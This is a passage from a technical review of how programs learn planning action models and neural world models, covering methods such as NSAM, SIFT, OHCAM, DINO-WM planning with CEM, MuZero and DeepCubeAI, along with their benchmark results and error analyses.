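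| Map | Cloning, 5 steps | Cloning, 12 or more | NSAM, 5 steps | NSAM, 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 10×10 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 15×15 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Cloning got much worse as maps grew and solutions lengthened. An early mistake by the cloned policy can put the player in a situation the expert never faced, or use up wood the player needs later, whereas the planner can check the whole sequence before the first move. An NSAM model learned on 6×6 maps also did almost as well on larger maps as one trained on those maps. The cloned network couldn't transfer to larger maps because the number of possible actions depends on the size of the map.

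Cloning learned the easier task, the sword, from fewer traces. With 40 traces it solved more than 80% of problems on every map size, and NSAM did not. With 100 traces, NSAM had caught up and was ahead on the larger maps. Benyamin and colleagues also gave the planner much more time, up to an hour for each pogo-stick problem on the largest maps, while a trained network picks each action almost instantly.

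People had supplied a lot of knowledge before NSAM started. They chose the predicates and the numeric quantities, such as the player's position and the number of planks, and the program could observe all of these without error. They also gave the player actions that teleport it to any cell, so neither method had to find a path. These choices didn't all favour NSAM. On a 15×15 map, its planner had more than 50,000 grounded actions to choose from, while the cloned policy had only 231, and its input also included what was directly in front of the player.

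The expert traces are a more serious limitation. Benyamin and colleagues produced them by writing a numeric planning model of each task by hand and running Metric-FF on it, so NSAM was recovering a model that already existed. The study shows that the learned model is good enough to plan with, but not that learning it saves labour. Showing that would require traces that take less work to produce, such as recordings of people playing the game.

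### Learning without an expert

A program can also collect its own traces. In the same study, Benyamin and colleagues tested RAMP, which combines NSAM and Metric-FF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. RAMP starts each attempt by searching for a plan with the model it has learned so far. If it finds none, PPO chooses the actions. Whenever PPO reaches the goal, NSAM updates the model. RAMP then uses the updated model to search for a better solution, which becomes an extra training example for PPO.

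If the planner still finds no plan, RAMP shortens PPO's route. In one illustration, a robot crosses a 3×3 grid from corner to corner in six moves, including a step to the right that it immediately reverses. RAMP removes this loop, leaving four moves. According to the learned model, a single diagonal move can replace a move up and a move right, so RAMP makes this replacement twice, leaving two moves.

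Benyamin and colleagues also ran RAMP with parts removed. These are the success rates for the pogo stick after 50 practice problems:

| Version | 6×6 | 10×10 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| PPO with loops removed | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| PPO with loops removed and model-based shortcuts | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| RAMP, including the planner | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

On the largest maps, nearly all the improvement came from using the learned model to find shortcuts. The planner added little there, perhaps because it often couldn't find a plan in such large problems. RAMP's solutions were also far shorter than PPO's, in some cases about a hundredth of the length. A follow-up, *RAMP* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2026), reports that the method also beats PPO on numeric domains from the planning competitions.

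RAMP explores only as a by-product of trying to reach the goal. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin et al., 2026) presents NOAM, which favours actions expected to be informative. NOAM maintains a cautious model and an optimistic one, and learns from failures as well as successes. Its models were good enough to solve most problems in standard numeric domains.

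Exploration loses part of SAM's appeal, because the program has to try actions that may fail. Failure is acceptable in a video game, and a delivery company loses only a few minutes if it tries to load a package that isn't there. The company loses much more if it lets a loaded truck run out of fuel to find out how far it can go, and the robots inside a patient's body can't experiment at all.

### Effects that depend on the circumstances

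Exploration is especially useful when an action's effects vary, because ordinary traces may not include the cases that reveal the variation. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a robot that wipes plates. Wiping with a clean sponge cleans the plate, but wiping with a dirty one makes it dirtier. Wiping also knocks off a soda can standing on the plate, even though the can isn't a parameter of the action, just as the paycheck isn't a parameter of carrying the briefcase.

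Their program, OHCAM, keeps several hypotheses about each possible effect and gives each a weight proportional to

α^c × ε^e,

where c is the number of conditions in the hypothesis, e is the number of observations it gets wrong, and α and ε are numbers between 0 and 1. (This ε is unrelated to the one in SAM's bound.) Suppose both are 0.1, and that in 40 wipes the sponge was clean 30 times and cleaned the plate each time, but was dirty 10 times and never did. The hypothesis "wiping always cleans the plate" has no conditions and ten errors, so its weight is 0.1¹⁰. "Wiping cleans the plate if the sponge is clean" has one condition and no errors, so its weight is 0.1. If the camera misreads one plate, the better hypothesis loses a factor of ten but stays well ahead. In SAM, one such misreading could delete a real precondition for good.

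OHCAM starts with the simplest hypotheses and adds conditions only when they are needed to explain the data, so it doesn't have to consider every combination. To choose its next action, it simulates short sequences of actions and favors those for which the likely hypotheses predict the most different outcomes. For example, if it is unsure whether the sponge has to be clean, it will try wiping with a dirty one.

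Jewett and colleagues compared OHCAM with several other learners on six domains, allowing 100 actions for learning. OHCAM's models solved at least 96% of the test problems in five domains and 70% in the sixth. Conditional-SAM, a version of SAM for conditional effects, learned from expert traces that included some random actions. It did about as well in two domains, but solved only 60% of the problems in a briefcase domain, where OHCAM solved all of them, and none in a domain based on the puzzle Nurikabe. Much of this gap arises because Conditional-SAM needs more than 100 actions to rule out all the conditions that might matter. OHCAM uses its most likely hypothesis instead, so its plans aren't guaranteed to work.

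Jewett and colleagues also tested OHCAM on a real robot arm, where about 5% of the data were wrong because of errors in perception and movement. After 250 actions, OHCAM solved every test task in the plate-wiping domain and in one with magnetic blocks that stick together. A model without conditional effects solved at most 40% of them.

Observations can also be incomplete. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tests a learner on images with parts covered up, including the parts that an action affects, and finds that it still recovers the action models reliably. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations*, by Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, deals with several agents acting at once, which may make it unclear whose action caused a change. OHCAM can't yet handle hidden facts, and people still have to give it the predicates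 and the parameters of every action. For the robot, people also programmed the skills for carrying out each action and the camera system that locates the objects.

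## Learning the vocabulary as well as the rules

SAM and related algorithms start from predicates that people have chosen. Once someone decides to describe deliveries with `at` and `in`, `load` has a short list of possible preconditions, and each recorded delivery can rule some of them out. A program that must also choose the predicates doesn't start with such a list.

A program that learns its own vocabulary can also fit the records in too many ways. Suppose the records cover one truck and three cities. The program could invent a symbol for each recorded situation and store the fact that driving to B in situation 5 leads to situation 8. This reproduces every recorded trip but predicts nothing about situations outside the records. Symbols such as "truck1 is in A" are better because they can describe new combinations of the same objects, but they can't describe a second truck or a fourth city.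 Only a predicate with parameters, such as at(truck, city), carries over to new objects. All three vocabularies fit the records perfectly, so a good fit is no reason to choose the third.

### Finding predicates in a list of actions

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2025) show in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* that a program can find predicates without observing any states, though they consider only predicates with parameters. Their program, SIFT, needs only a list of actions and the objects involved in each. An earlier family of programs, LOCM, used the same input but relied on rules of thumb and could fail even in simple domains.

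SIFT assumes that an action never adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. If two actions change the same fact, and nothing changes it in between, one of them must add it and the other must delete it. Here is how this works for six entries in a delivery log:

1. load package1 into truck1 at A
2. move truck1 from A to B
3. unload package1 from truck1 at B
4. load package1 into truck1 at B
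5. move truck1 from B to C
6. move truck1 from C to B

SIFT has no information about what action names such as "load" or "move" mean. It proposes a hidden predicate by choosing which actions change the predicate and which of their arguments the predicate applies to. It then tries to label each kind of change as adding or deleting, so that successive changes to the same fact always have opposite labels. If no such labelling exists, SIFT rejects the proposed predicate.

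| Predicate about | Changed by | Changes in the log | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a package | loading | load, load | rejected | |
| a package | loading, unloading | load, unload, load | accepted | on board a truck |
| a package and a city | loading, unloading | package1 and B: unload, load | accepted | where the package is |
| a truck and a city | arriving | truck1 and B: arrive, arrive | rejected | |
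| a truck and a city | arriving, leaving | truck1 and B: arrive, leave, arrive | accepted | where the truck is |
| a truck and a city | leaving | one departure from each city | accepted for now | |

The last proposal is wrong, but nothing in the log contradicts it yet because the truck has left each city only once. If the truck leaves B again, SIFT will find two departures from B in a row and reject the proposal. The test also doesn't distinguish a predicate from its opposite, so SIFT might learn "not on board" instead of "on board", which works equally well for planning.

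To find the preconditions, SIFT works out when each fact was true. Truck1 left A in entry 2 and did not move in entry 1, so it was in A when it loaded the package there. In every recorded loading and unloading, the truck was in the city where it took place, so SIFT makes this a precondition, much as SAM would.

Roads never change, so this test can't detect them. SIFT instead records which combinations of objects each action has occurred with. On a new map, someone still has to list the possible trips.

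In Gripper, a standard domain about a robot carrying balls between rooms, a two-place predicate could depend on any of 14 combinations of an action and two of its arguments, which gives 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 possible predicates. SIFT reduces these to 12 by inferring types from the log and removing duplicates. It infers that two argument positions take the same type of object if the same object appears in both.

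### What SIFT guarantees, and how much data it used

SIFT never rejects a predicate that belongs to the real domain if the log is correct and SIFT's assumption about actions holds. Gösgens and colleagues also prove that some finite set of traces rules out every wrong predicate, if the traces mark where they pass through the same state. The learned model then allows exactly the same action sequences as the real one. But there is no known general way to tell whether a given set of traces is enough, and Gösgens and colleagues think the question may be undecidable.

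The tests of SIFT covered 14 standard domains and variants. SIFT learned from five random traces of one problem in each, and the learned models were checked on other, mostly larger problems. The models passed every check in 12 domains, where the traces ranged from 25 actions each for the Tower of Hanoi to 800 for a grid with doors that can be locked and unlocked. Fewer traces were often not enough. In a delivery domain, for example, a single trace produced a correct model in only 36% of runs.

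SIFT failed in the other two domains even with traces of 10,000 actions. One was Sokoban, where random moves soon push boxes into corners and leave little more to learn. The other was a version of the grid in which doors can't be locked again. Each door opens only once per trace, from one side, so no trace can show that opening it from another side has the same result. SIFT learned both domains once the traces marked which states were the same.

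SIFT often finds more predicates than the hand-written model contains. For the 8-puzzle, in which eight tiles slide around a 3×3 board, the hand-written model has two predicates that actions can change, while SIFT's has 26. The extra ones, such as whether the empty cell is to the right of a given position, are correct but redundant. They also come without names, so a person has to work out what each one means before using it to write a goal.

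### When the log leaves objects out

A driver would probably log "unloaded package1" without listing the truck and the city. SIFT needs all three because a STRIPS action must list every object that appears in its preconditions or effects. Whoever keeps the log must therefore already know a lot about the model that SIFT is supposed to discover.

*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) relaxes this requirement with a variant of STRIPS called STRIPS+. An action in STRIPS+ can omit an object if the preconditions identify it. In "unload package1", for example, the omitted truck is the one that contains package1, and the omitted city is the one where that truck is. The 1998 version of PDDL had a similar feature.

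Their program, SYNTH, searches the recorded states for descriptions that pick out exactly one object every time an action occurs. It learned correct models of all 14 test domains from a single trace each, of 100 to 10,000 steps, although the actions named only about half of their objects on average. But SYNTH has to observe the states, which are described in predicates that people have chosen. In four domains, Jansen and colleagues could remove a few of these predicates because the remaining ones implied them.

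A description can also work only by coincidence. When Gripper has two rooms, "the room where the robot isn't" identifies the robot's destination, but with three rooms the phrase is ambiguous. A model that learned this description with two rooms therefore wouldn't transfer.

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) combine the two approaches in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*. Their program SIFT+ looks for hidden predicates in which one object determines another, as a truck determines the one city it is in. If the log records only "truck1 moved to B", SIFT+ can propose a predicate that becomes true of truck1 and B and stops being true of truck1 and its previous city. This predicate gives each truck's location, so SIFT+ can then fill in the missing departure cities and use them to find further predicates. A related program, SYNTH+, also uses whatever predicates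 it can observe. Some of these observations can be local, such as when an agent sees only what is in its own cell.

| Program | Objects named in the log | States observed | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | all | none | invented |
| SYNTH | about half | complete or nearly so | supplied |
| SIFT+ | about 55% | none, but the log marks repeated states | invented |
| SYNTH+ | those needed to choose the action | some predicates | partly supplied, partly invented |

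SIFT+ learned a correct model in all 14 of its tests, though the hardest, a domain with drivers who walk between trucks, took 31 hours. SYNTH+ learned a correct model in three more tests that neither SIFT+ nor SYNTH could handle. These tests favoured the programs in one respect, because the experimenters removed only objects that the programs could infer. The proofs also require that no two predicates depend on each other to be learned, and that the agent can always get back to its starting state. None of these programs is designed for logs that contain mistakes. A single wrong entry can make SIFT reject a real predicate, though Gösgens and colleagues suggest waiting for several contradictions before rejecting one.

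### Learning symbols from images

Camera images lack the names for objects and actions that even a sparse log contains. Latplan, which Asai and Fukunaga presented in 2018, was an early attempt to work without these names. It learns from pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after a move. One neural network turns each image into a list of true-or-false values, and the system learns how moves change these values. A classical planner can then search for a sequence of moves that leads from one image to another.

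Latplan invents its whole vocabulary. But as Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026) explain in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, people can't interpret its symbols, and the symbols apply only to a fixed set of objects, just as "truck1 is in A" applies only to truck1 and A. Anyone who wants to set a goal has to supply a picture of it.

Xi and colleagues use more human input to get rules that people can read and apply to new objects. They supply the predicates, the objects, the name and parameters of each action, and a symbolic description of the first and last state in each image sequence. The system infers the rest from the images in between, including which actions took place. One network predicts the facts in each image, another predicts the action between two states, and a third component learns the actions' preconditions and effects.

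The system's states, actions and rules can agree with one another and still be wrong. In the blocks world, for example, picking a block up from the table looks much like taking it off another block. If the system confuses the two actions, it may adjust its rules to fit the mistake, which makes the mistake look correct. Xi and colleagues therefore regularly pause training to run an optimisation program on three or four sequences. The program finds states, actions and rules that are logically consistent and as close as possible to the networks' predictions, and the networks then train on these corrections.

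With 2,000 sequences per test, split between training and testing, the system recovered the exact rules in all six tests:

| Test | Steps per sequence | Facts correct | Actions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, handwritten characters | 3 | 97.81% | 85.33% |
| Blocks world, drawn blocks | 3 | 99.29% | 88.67% |
| Gripper | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 9 | 99.89% | 99.56% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 | 98.55% | 81.40% |
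| 8-puzzle | 5 | 99.77% | 92.60% |

In one test, the system could thus learn perfect rules while still misidentifying almost a fifth of the actions. The optimisation takes much longer as sequences grow, which limits the method to short ones for now.

Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, work without images to solve one part of this problem more reliably. Their network, DIAS, receives the name of each action and complete symbolic states, whose predicates people still supply. It is not told which objects each action involves, so it learns this together with the rules, by gradually adjusting a probability for every possible precondition and effect.

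DIAS learned a model equivalent to the real one in 110 of 140 runs, including every run in nine of the 14 domains. Reiter and colleagues then roughly simulated camera errors by flipping an average of one randomly chosen fact in each recorded transition. With these errors, DIAS succeeded in only 27 of 70 runs, and it failed every run in four of the nine domains it had always learned from clean data. More training data didn't help in the blocks world, one of those four.

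### Predicates that a robot can check

A robot needs a way to tell from its sensors whether a predicate is true. For this it uses a classifier, which takes particular objects and the current sensor data and returns true or false.

*From Reals to Logic and Back*, by Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava, presents a method that learns predicates and their classifiers together from recordings of robot movements that nobody has labelled or divided into actions. The method tracks the position of one object relative to another and finds regions that successful recordings pass through unusually often. When a robot picks up cans, for example, its gripper keeps returning to the same position relative to a can, wherever the can stands. This region becomes a predicate that people would call "holding", and its classifier checks whether the gripper is inside the region. Entering and leaving the region become the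 actions of picking up and putting down.

Because the regions are relative, they apply to any number of objects. After training with three planks, one robot built structures with 30 planks in simulation and another built with 18 real planks. The method needed at most 200 recordings per setting, half of them failures. But its classifiers take the exact position and orientation of each object as input, so a real robot needs another system to estimate these from camera images.

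In *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models through Environment Interaction*, Kienle, Alt and colleagues describe LODGE, which uses a language model to propose predicates and write a classifier for each as a short Python program. An earlier version, *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025), left predicate learning for future work. The new version tries out actions, and a second model that can interpret images labels the results. If a classifier's outputs differ from these labels too often, LODGE first adjusts the classifier's numerical settings, such as how close two parts must be to count as touching. If the mismatch is severe, the language model rewrites the program.

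Kienle and colleagues measured the classifiers for assembling a lamp by F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's "true" answers that are correct with the share of true facts it finds. LODGE scored a perfect 1.00, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for two earlier methods. It assembled the lamp in two of three runs and solved every round-table task after reusing what it had learned from the lamp. But it solved only 20% of the tasks for a square table and 14% for a stool and a desk. The two other planning methods had to produce only the predicates and actions, yet they solved at most 17% of the tasks for the lamp or the round table and none for the other furniture.

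*UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) draws on far more data, using 12,393 videos of robots handling objects. A model that interprets images proposed predicates and actions for each video, then a planner and a language model checked the results on invented test problems. The combined collection has 2,875 predicates and 3,137 actions. Many predicates are different names for the same thing, which breaks plans because an action that makes one true won't satisfy a precondition that uses the other. For a given type of task, the system therefore selects the predicates and actions from relevant videos and merges equivalent predicates.

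From 40 videos, the system built a domain model with 78 predicates and 61 actions, which it used to solve 85% of 100 new household and tabletop tasks. Using only the model from the single most relevant video, it solved 19%. People operated the robot by remote control in these tests, so the 85% measures planning and excludes failures of movement.

### When the planner starts from a false state

In UniDomain, a model generates the initial facts from a picture of the scene, without separate classifiers, and the planner treats those facts as true. LODGE's planner likewise relies on its classifiers' output. A single misread predicate can therefore spoil a plan even if every rule in the domain model is correct.

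Suppose a camera system fills in the initial state for the truck delivery, and package1 is in B. What happens next depends on the mistake:

- The system reports package1 in A, where the truck is. The planner tells the truck to load it there, which fails at once and reveals the error.
- The system overlooks package1. Under the closed-world assumption the package is then nowhere, and a complete planner reports that no plan exists.
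- The system mistakes another package in C for package1. The goal now appears to be true already, so the planner returns an empty plan. A validator accepts it, and the package stays in B.

The last mistake is the hardest to notice because no action takes place, so there is no result to check. A safe action model wouldn't prevent it either, since its guarantee covers the effects of actions, not whether the plan starts from the real state.

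Even a small error rate per fact can leave many states with at least one error. In the blocks-world test with handwritten characters, Xi and colleagues' system judged 36 facts per state and got 97.81% of them right. If the errors were independent, it would read a whole state correctly about 45% of the time (0.9781³⁶). For the 8-puzzle, with 153 facts per state and 99.77% accuracy, the figure is about 70%. Errors probably cluster in the same images, so the real percentages may be higher.

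Monitoring helps only if the second reading is better than the first. If a table leg slips out of the gripper and the classifier still outputs "holding", the observed state matches the prediction and the robot continues. When the observed and predicted states differ, LODGE's recovery method revises the rules for an action, so a misreading could also lead it to change a correct rule.

Ye and colleagues report that small errors in reading the scene or assigning types often left one rival planner with an unsolvable problem. In their own tests, they assumed that the robot could see everything relevant, and they suggest probabilistic languages such as RDDL to handle hidden objects and unreliable perception. A planner that allowed for a misread label could have someone check the label before the truck leaves.

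## Neural world models learned from raw experience

LODGE and UniDomain turn camera images into predicates before they plan. A neural world model instead turns each image into a latent state, a vector of numbers that represents the state of the environment, and predicts how an action will change those numbers. Nobody has to choose a vocabulary of predicates or write action schemas, but people still decide what the sensors record, which actions are available and what the system should achieve.

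### The encoder and the predictor

Two neural networks do the work. An encoder E turns an image s into a latent state z = E(s), and a predictor F takes latent states and actions and outputs the next latent state. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by a team at Meta and several universities, trains its predictor on recordings that alternate between images and actions, with T images in each. One part of the training loss checks each step separately:

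L_step = 1/(T − 1) · Σₖ ‖F(z₁…zₖ, a₁…aₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖₁,   k = 1, …, T − 1

The bars with a subscript 1 add up the absolute differences between two vectors. If the predictor outputs (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder turns the next image into (0.4, 0.5), the loss is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The predictor always receives the true latent states up to that moment, so this loss can't show what happens when one prediction builds on another. A second loss therefore starts from the first image alone and feeds each prediction back into the predictor:

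L_roll = Σⱼ ‖F(a₁…aⱼ; z₁) − zⱼ₊₁‖₁,   j = 2, …, T − 1

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two.

If training could also change the encoder, it could get a perfect score by turning every image into the same vector, which would be easy to predict but useless. A common safeguard is to use an encoder already trained on a large collection of images or videos and leave it unchanged (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *LaLa-World*). Two widely used models, V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM, do this. Other systems require a third network, a decoder, to reconstruct the image from the latent state, or train the latent state to predict rewards.

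### One planning loop in full

The goal is usually another image, such as a photograph of a cube in its target position. Many systems then search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which improves random guesses in rounds. The numbers below are the settings that Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* to test several published models:

1. Encode the current image as z and the goal image as z_g.
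2. Draw 300 random action sequences from a normal distribution. Each has 25 actions, in five blocks of five.
3. Run the predictor through each sequence, one block at a time, and compute the distance between the final predicted state and z_g. This is the sequence's cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, and set the mean and spread of the distribution to theirs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 30 rounds. The final mean is the plan.
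6. Execute the first block, take a new image and start again from step 1.

Suppose a robot has to push a cube 10 cm to the right, and the model predicts that the cube moves exactly as far as the push. If the first guesses for the push are −3, 2, 6, 8 and 15 cm, the best two are 6 and 8, so the next guesses centre on 7. Later guesses move closer to 10.

With these settings, one plan takes 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions. Unlike a complete PDDL planner, CEM can't show that a goal is unreachable, because it tries only a sample of the possible sequences.

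Replanning in step 6 is called model predictive control. It limits the damage from bad predictions, because each new image replaces a predicted state with an observed one. It can't remove errors in the encoder. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) points out that these errors affect both the starting state and the goal.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it used the rules of each game to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) presents DeepMind's successor program, MuZero, which looks ahead with a learned model instead.

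Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on promising ones. As Schrittwieser and Antonoglou explain in a poster of the same title, MuZero runs this search in every position and then picks moves in proportion to how often the search tried them. To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game, runs the predictor through the next five moves, and adds up three errors at each step:

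L = Σₖ (reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ),   k = 0, …, 5

The value is the expected final result, and the policy is the probability the search gave to each move. The loss has no term for reconstructing the board, so the latent state needs to hold only what helps with these three predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in all three board games. It also set a new record on a set of 57 Atari video games. But it still received some information from the rules:

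| Information | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the board and list of all possible moves | supplied | supplied |
| Legal moves in the current position | supplied | supplied |
| Legal moves in positions further ahead | supplied | learned |
| Position that results from a move in the search | supplied | learned, as a latent state |
| Whether a position in the search ends the game | supplied | learned |
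| End and winner of each game played | supplied | supplied |
| Points at each step in Atari | not applicable | supplied |

MuZero's training games also ran on a program that applied the full rules, so it could play as many games as it needed without risking damage to any equipment. For each board game, it used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips to play and another 16 to train. The result shows that a learned model can replace the rules inside a search without loss of strength, but not that learning the rules takes less effort than writing them by hand, since a programmer can write down the rules of chess in an afternoon.

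The Dreamer programs, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use a learned model to train a policy instead of to search, much as Dyna-Q used its table. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct images and predict rewards, then trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. *Learning Discrete World Models for Heuristic Search* (Agostinelli and Soltani, 2024) reports that DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. After training, DreamerV3 follows the policy without using the model to look ahead.

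### How small errors add up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To get 100 steps right 90% of the time, it would need to be about 99.9% accurate per step. In practice, errors are rarely independent. After one mistake, the next prediction starts from a state that may never occur in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

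The simulation lemma limits how much harm such errors can do. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved an early version in the late 1990s. A version for plans of H steps makes these assumptions:

- The model and the real world start in the same state and give the same reward for the same state and action, between 0 and 1 per step.
- In every state and for every action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within d of the real probability.

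Then, for any policy, the total reward that the model predicts differs from the real expected total by at most

d · H(H − 1) / 2.

The proof pairs each real run with a simulated one. At each step, the two separate with probability at most d, so after t steps they have separated with probability at most t·d. Once they separate, each step can add at most 1 to the difference in total reward. Adding up t·d for t = 0 to H − 1 gives the bound. With d = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 49.5 out of a possible 100. With 200 steps, it is 199 out of 200, which guarantees almost nothing. The policy that scores best in the model can fall short of the best policy in the real environment by up to twice the bound.

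The second assumption is too strict for a predictor that outputs a single vector. If it puts a cube a tenth of a millimetre from its true position, it gives the real next state a probability of zero, so d is 1 and the lemma is useless. For such models it matters how quickly small gaps grow. If the error in one step is at most e and the predictor stretches any gap between two states by a factor of at most L, the error after n steps is at most

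e · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With L = 0.9, this never exceeds 10e. With L = 1.1, it reaches about 1,164e after 50 steps.

Physical contact makes gaps grow especially fast, because a tiny difference in force can determine whether a robot's foot grips or slips. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prismatic World Model* that a single network tends to average the two outcomes and so predicts neither well. They combined four smaller networks, with another network that sets the weight of each. This raised the average score on 30 simulated control tasks from 0.430 to 0.531. When they moved humanoid robots to a simulator with stiffer contacts, the combination succeeded 88% of the time and a single network 12%.

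### Plans that depend on the model's mistakes

The lemma also assumes that the error is small for every action in every state. A test on recorded data measures only the average error in situations like the recorded ones, but a planner also considers situations unlike them.

Suppose 300 routes each take ten hours, and a model's estimates are typically off by an hour in either direction. The route with the lowest estimate will seem to take only about seven hours, and a planner will choose it because of that error. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the planner compares more options.

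Tian and colleagues measured the effect by executing CEM's current plan in a simulator after every round. On the Wall task, where an agent has to go through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM's plans worked best after 11 rounds:

| Rounds of search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling as the real results got worse. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of their solved problems this way, and the other six lost at most 8%. The predicted cost barely helped distinguish good plans from bad ones.

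On Wall, part of the cause was that some position labels in the training data disagree with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels solved 82% of the problems. Limiting actions to the range in the data helped less, because the model can also mispredict combinations of actions within that range.

Tian and colleagues' remedy adapts an idea from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026). A small extra network estimates which action would lead from one predicted state to the next. If its estimate differs from the planned action, the plan gets a penalty. Many sequences of five moves lead to the same place, so Tian and colleagues compare only the sum of the actions in each five-move block. After 30 rounds, the penalty raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. In their tests, it added at most 3.1% to planning time. When the system replanned as it went, the penalty raised success on a cube-moving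 task from 70% to 81%.

*Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026) shows that the size of a model's error can matter less than whether the error stays the same throughout the search. The paper tested models that round their internal numbers coarsely to save computing time. Rounding to the nearest value cut success by up to 100 percentage points. Rounding up or down at random usually produced an equal or larger error per step but still allowed good planning. If the errors change from one round of the search to the next, a plan that looked good by luck soon loses its advantage.

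Not every failure comes from the model. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned predictor with the real simulator and left everything else unchanged. The results barely improved, and on one task they got worse, so the search must have been missing plans that work. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes splitting the failure rate accordingly:

failure rate = model error + search error

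Model error is the lowest failure rate any planner could reach within the same computing budget if it relied only on the costs the model assigns to plans. Search error is the rest of the actual failure rate, including failures from plans the model overrates if another planner of this kind could avoid them.

### Latent states that a planner can recognise again

A classical planner can easily detect that it has returned to an earlier state, because the same facts are true. Latent vectors for the same situation rarely match exactly, so a planner that uses them may search the same branches repeatedly.

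Agostinelli and Soltani solve this by rounding every number in the latent state to 0 or 1. Two states are the same if all their digits match. Rounding also removes small errors, since a prediction of 0.93 becomes 1 and a prediction of 0.12 becomes 0. An error can spread to later steps only if it is large enough to change a digit.

Their program, DeepCubeAI, trains the encoder and the predictor together with the loss

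L = (1 − ω) · L_reconstruction + ω · L_prediction.

The first term measures how well a decoder can restore the image, and the second measures how well the predicted digits match the encoded ones. The weight ω starts near 0 and rises to 0.5. Training the encoder before the predictor had produced a model that still made mistakes.

The data came from random moves, with images of the puzzle before and after each one. DeepCubeAI then used the learned model to generate practice problems and trained a heuristic on them. The table compares a full search with simply following the heuristic's best move:

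| Puzzle | Recorded moves | Solved with search | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube | 300,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 300,000 | 100% | 41.9% |
| IceSlider | 400,000 | 100% | 46.0% |
| DigitJump | 400,000 | 100% | 90.0% |

Agostinelli and Soltani also ran the model for 10,000 steps and compared it with a version without rounding. On the Rubik's cube, only the version without rounding drifted badly. On the other three puzzles, neither version drifted, perhaps because those puzzles' pictures change little from one move to the next.

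DeepCubeA, an earlier program with a hand-written model of the cube, found shorter solutions than DeepCubeAI, averaging 21.5 moves to 22.9, and examined about nine times as many states per second. But DeepCubeA needs a new network for each goal, while DeepCubeAI solved 999 of 1,000 cubes with the start and goal swapped. In the one failure, DeepCubeAI reached the goal but didn't recognise it, possibly because an error was too large for rounding to fix.

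These puzzles are fully visible and have no random effects. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* finds that discrete latent states also have advantages in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces.

### Planning in longer steps

Another way to limit accumulating error is to make fewer predictions. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds a second predictor that covers more time in each step. Its input is a macro-action, a short vector that summarises a series of ordinary actions. CEM first searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The first state on that route becomes a subgoal, and a second search finds the ordinary actions that reach it. The ordinary predictor was more accurate up to one second ahead, but beyond about 1.5 seconds, one long step was more accurate than a chain of up to 16 short ones.

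The team tested this on a real robot arm, which received a single picture of the goal for each task:

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

The single-level planner failed because reaching for the cup and lifting it don't make the scene look more like the goal. The briefcase errand posed the same problem, since taking out the paycheck doesn't bring the briefcase closer to the office. The two-level planner's remaining failures came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses.

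This is among the strongest real-robot results for planning with a latent model. A leading learned policy, π₀.₅-DROID, which takes instructions in words, did about as well with the cup (68%) but worse with the box (36%). The predictors learned from about 130 hours of robot recordings, and the encoder had already trained on more than a million hours of video.

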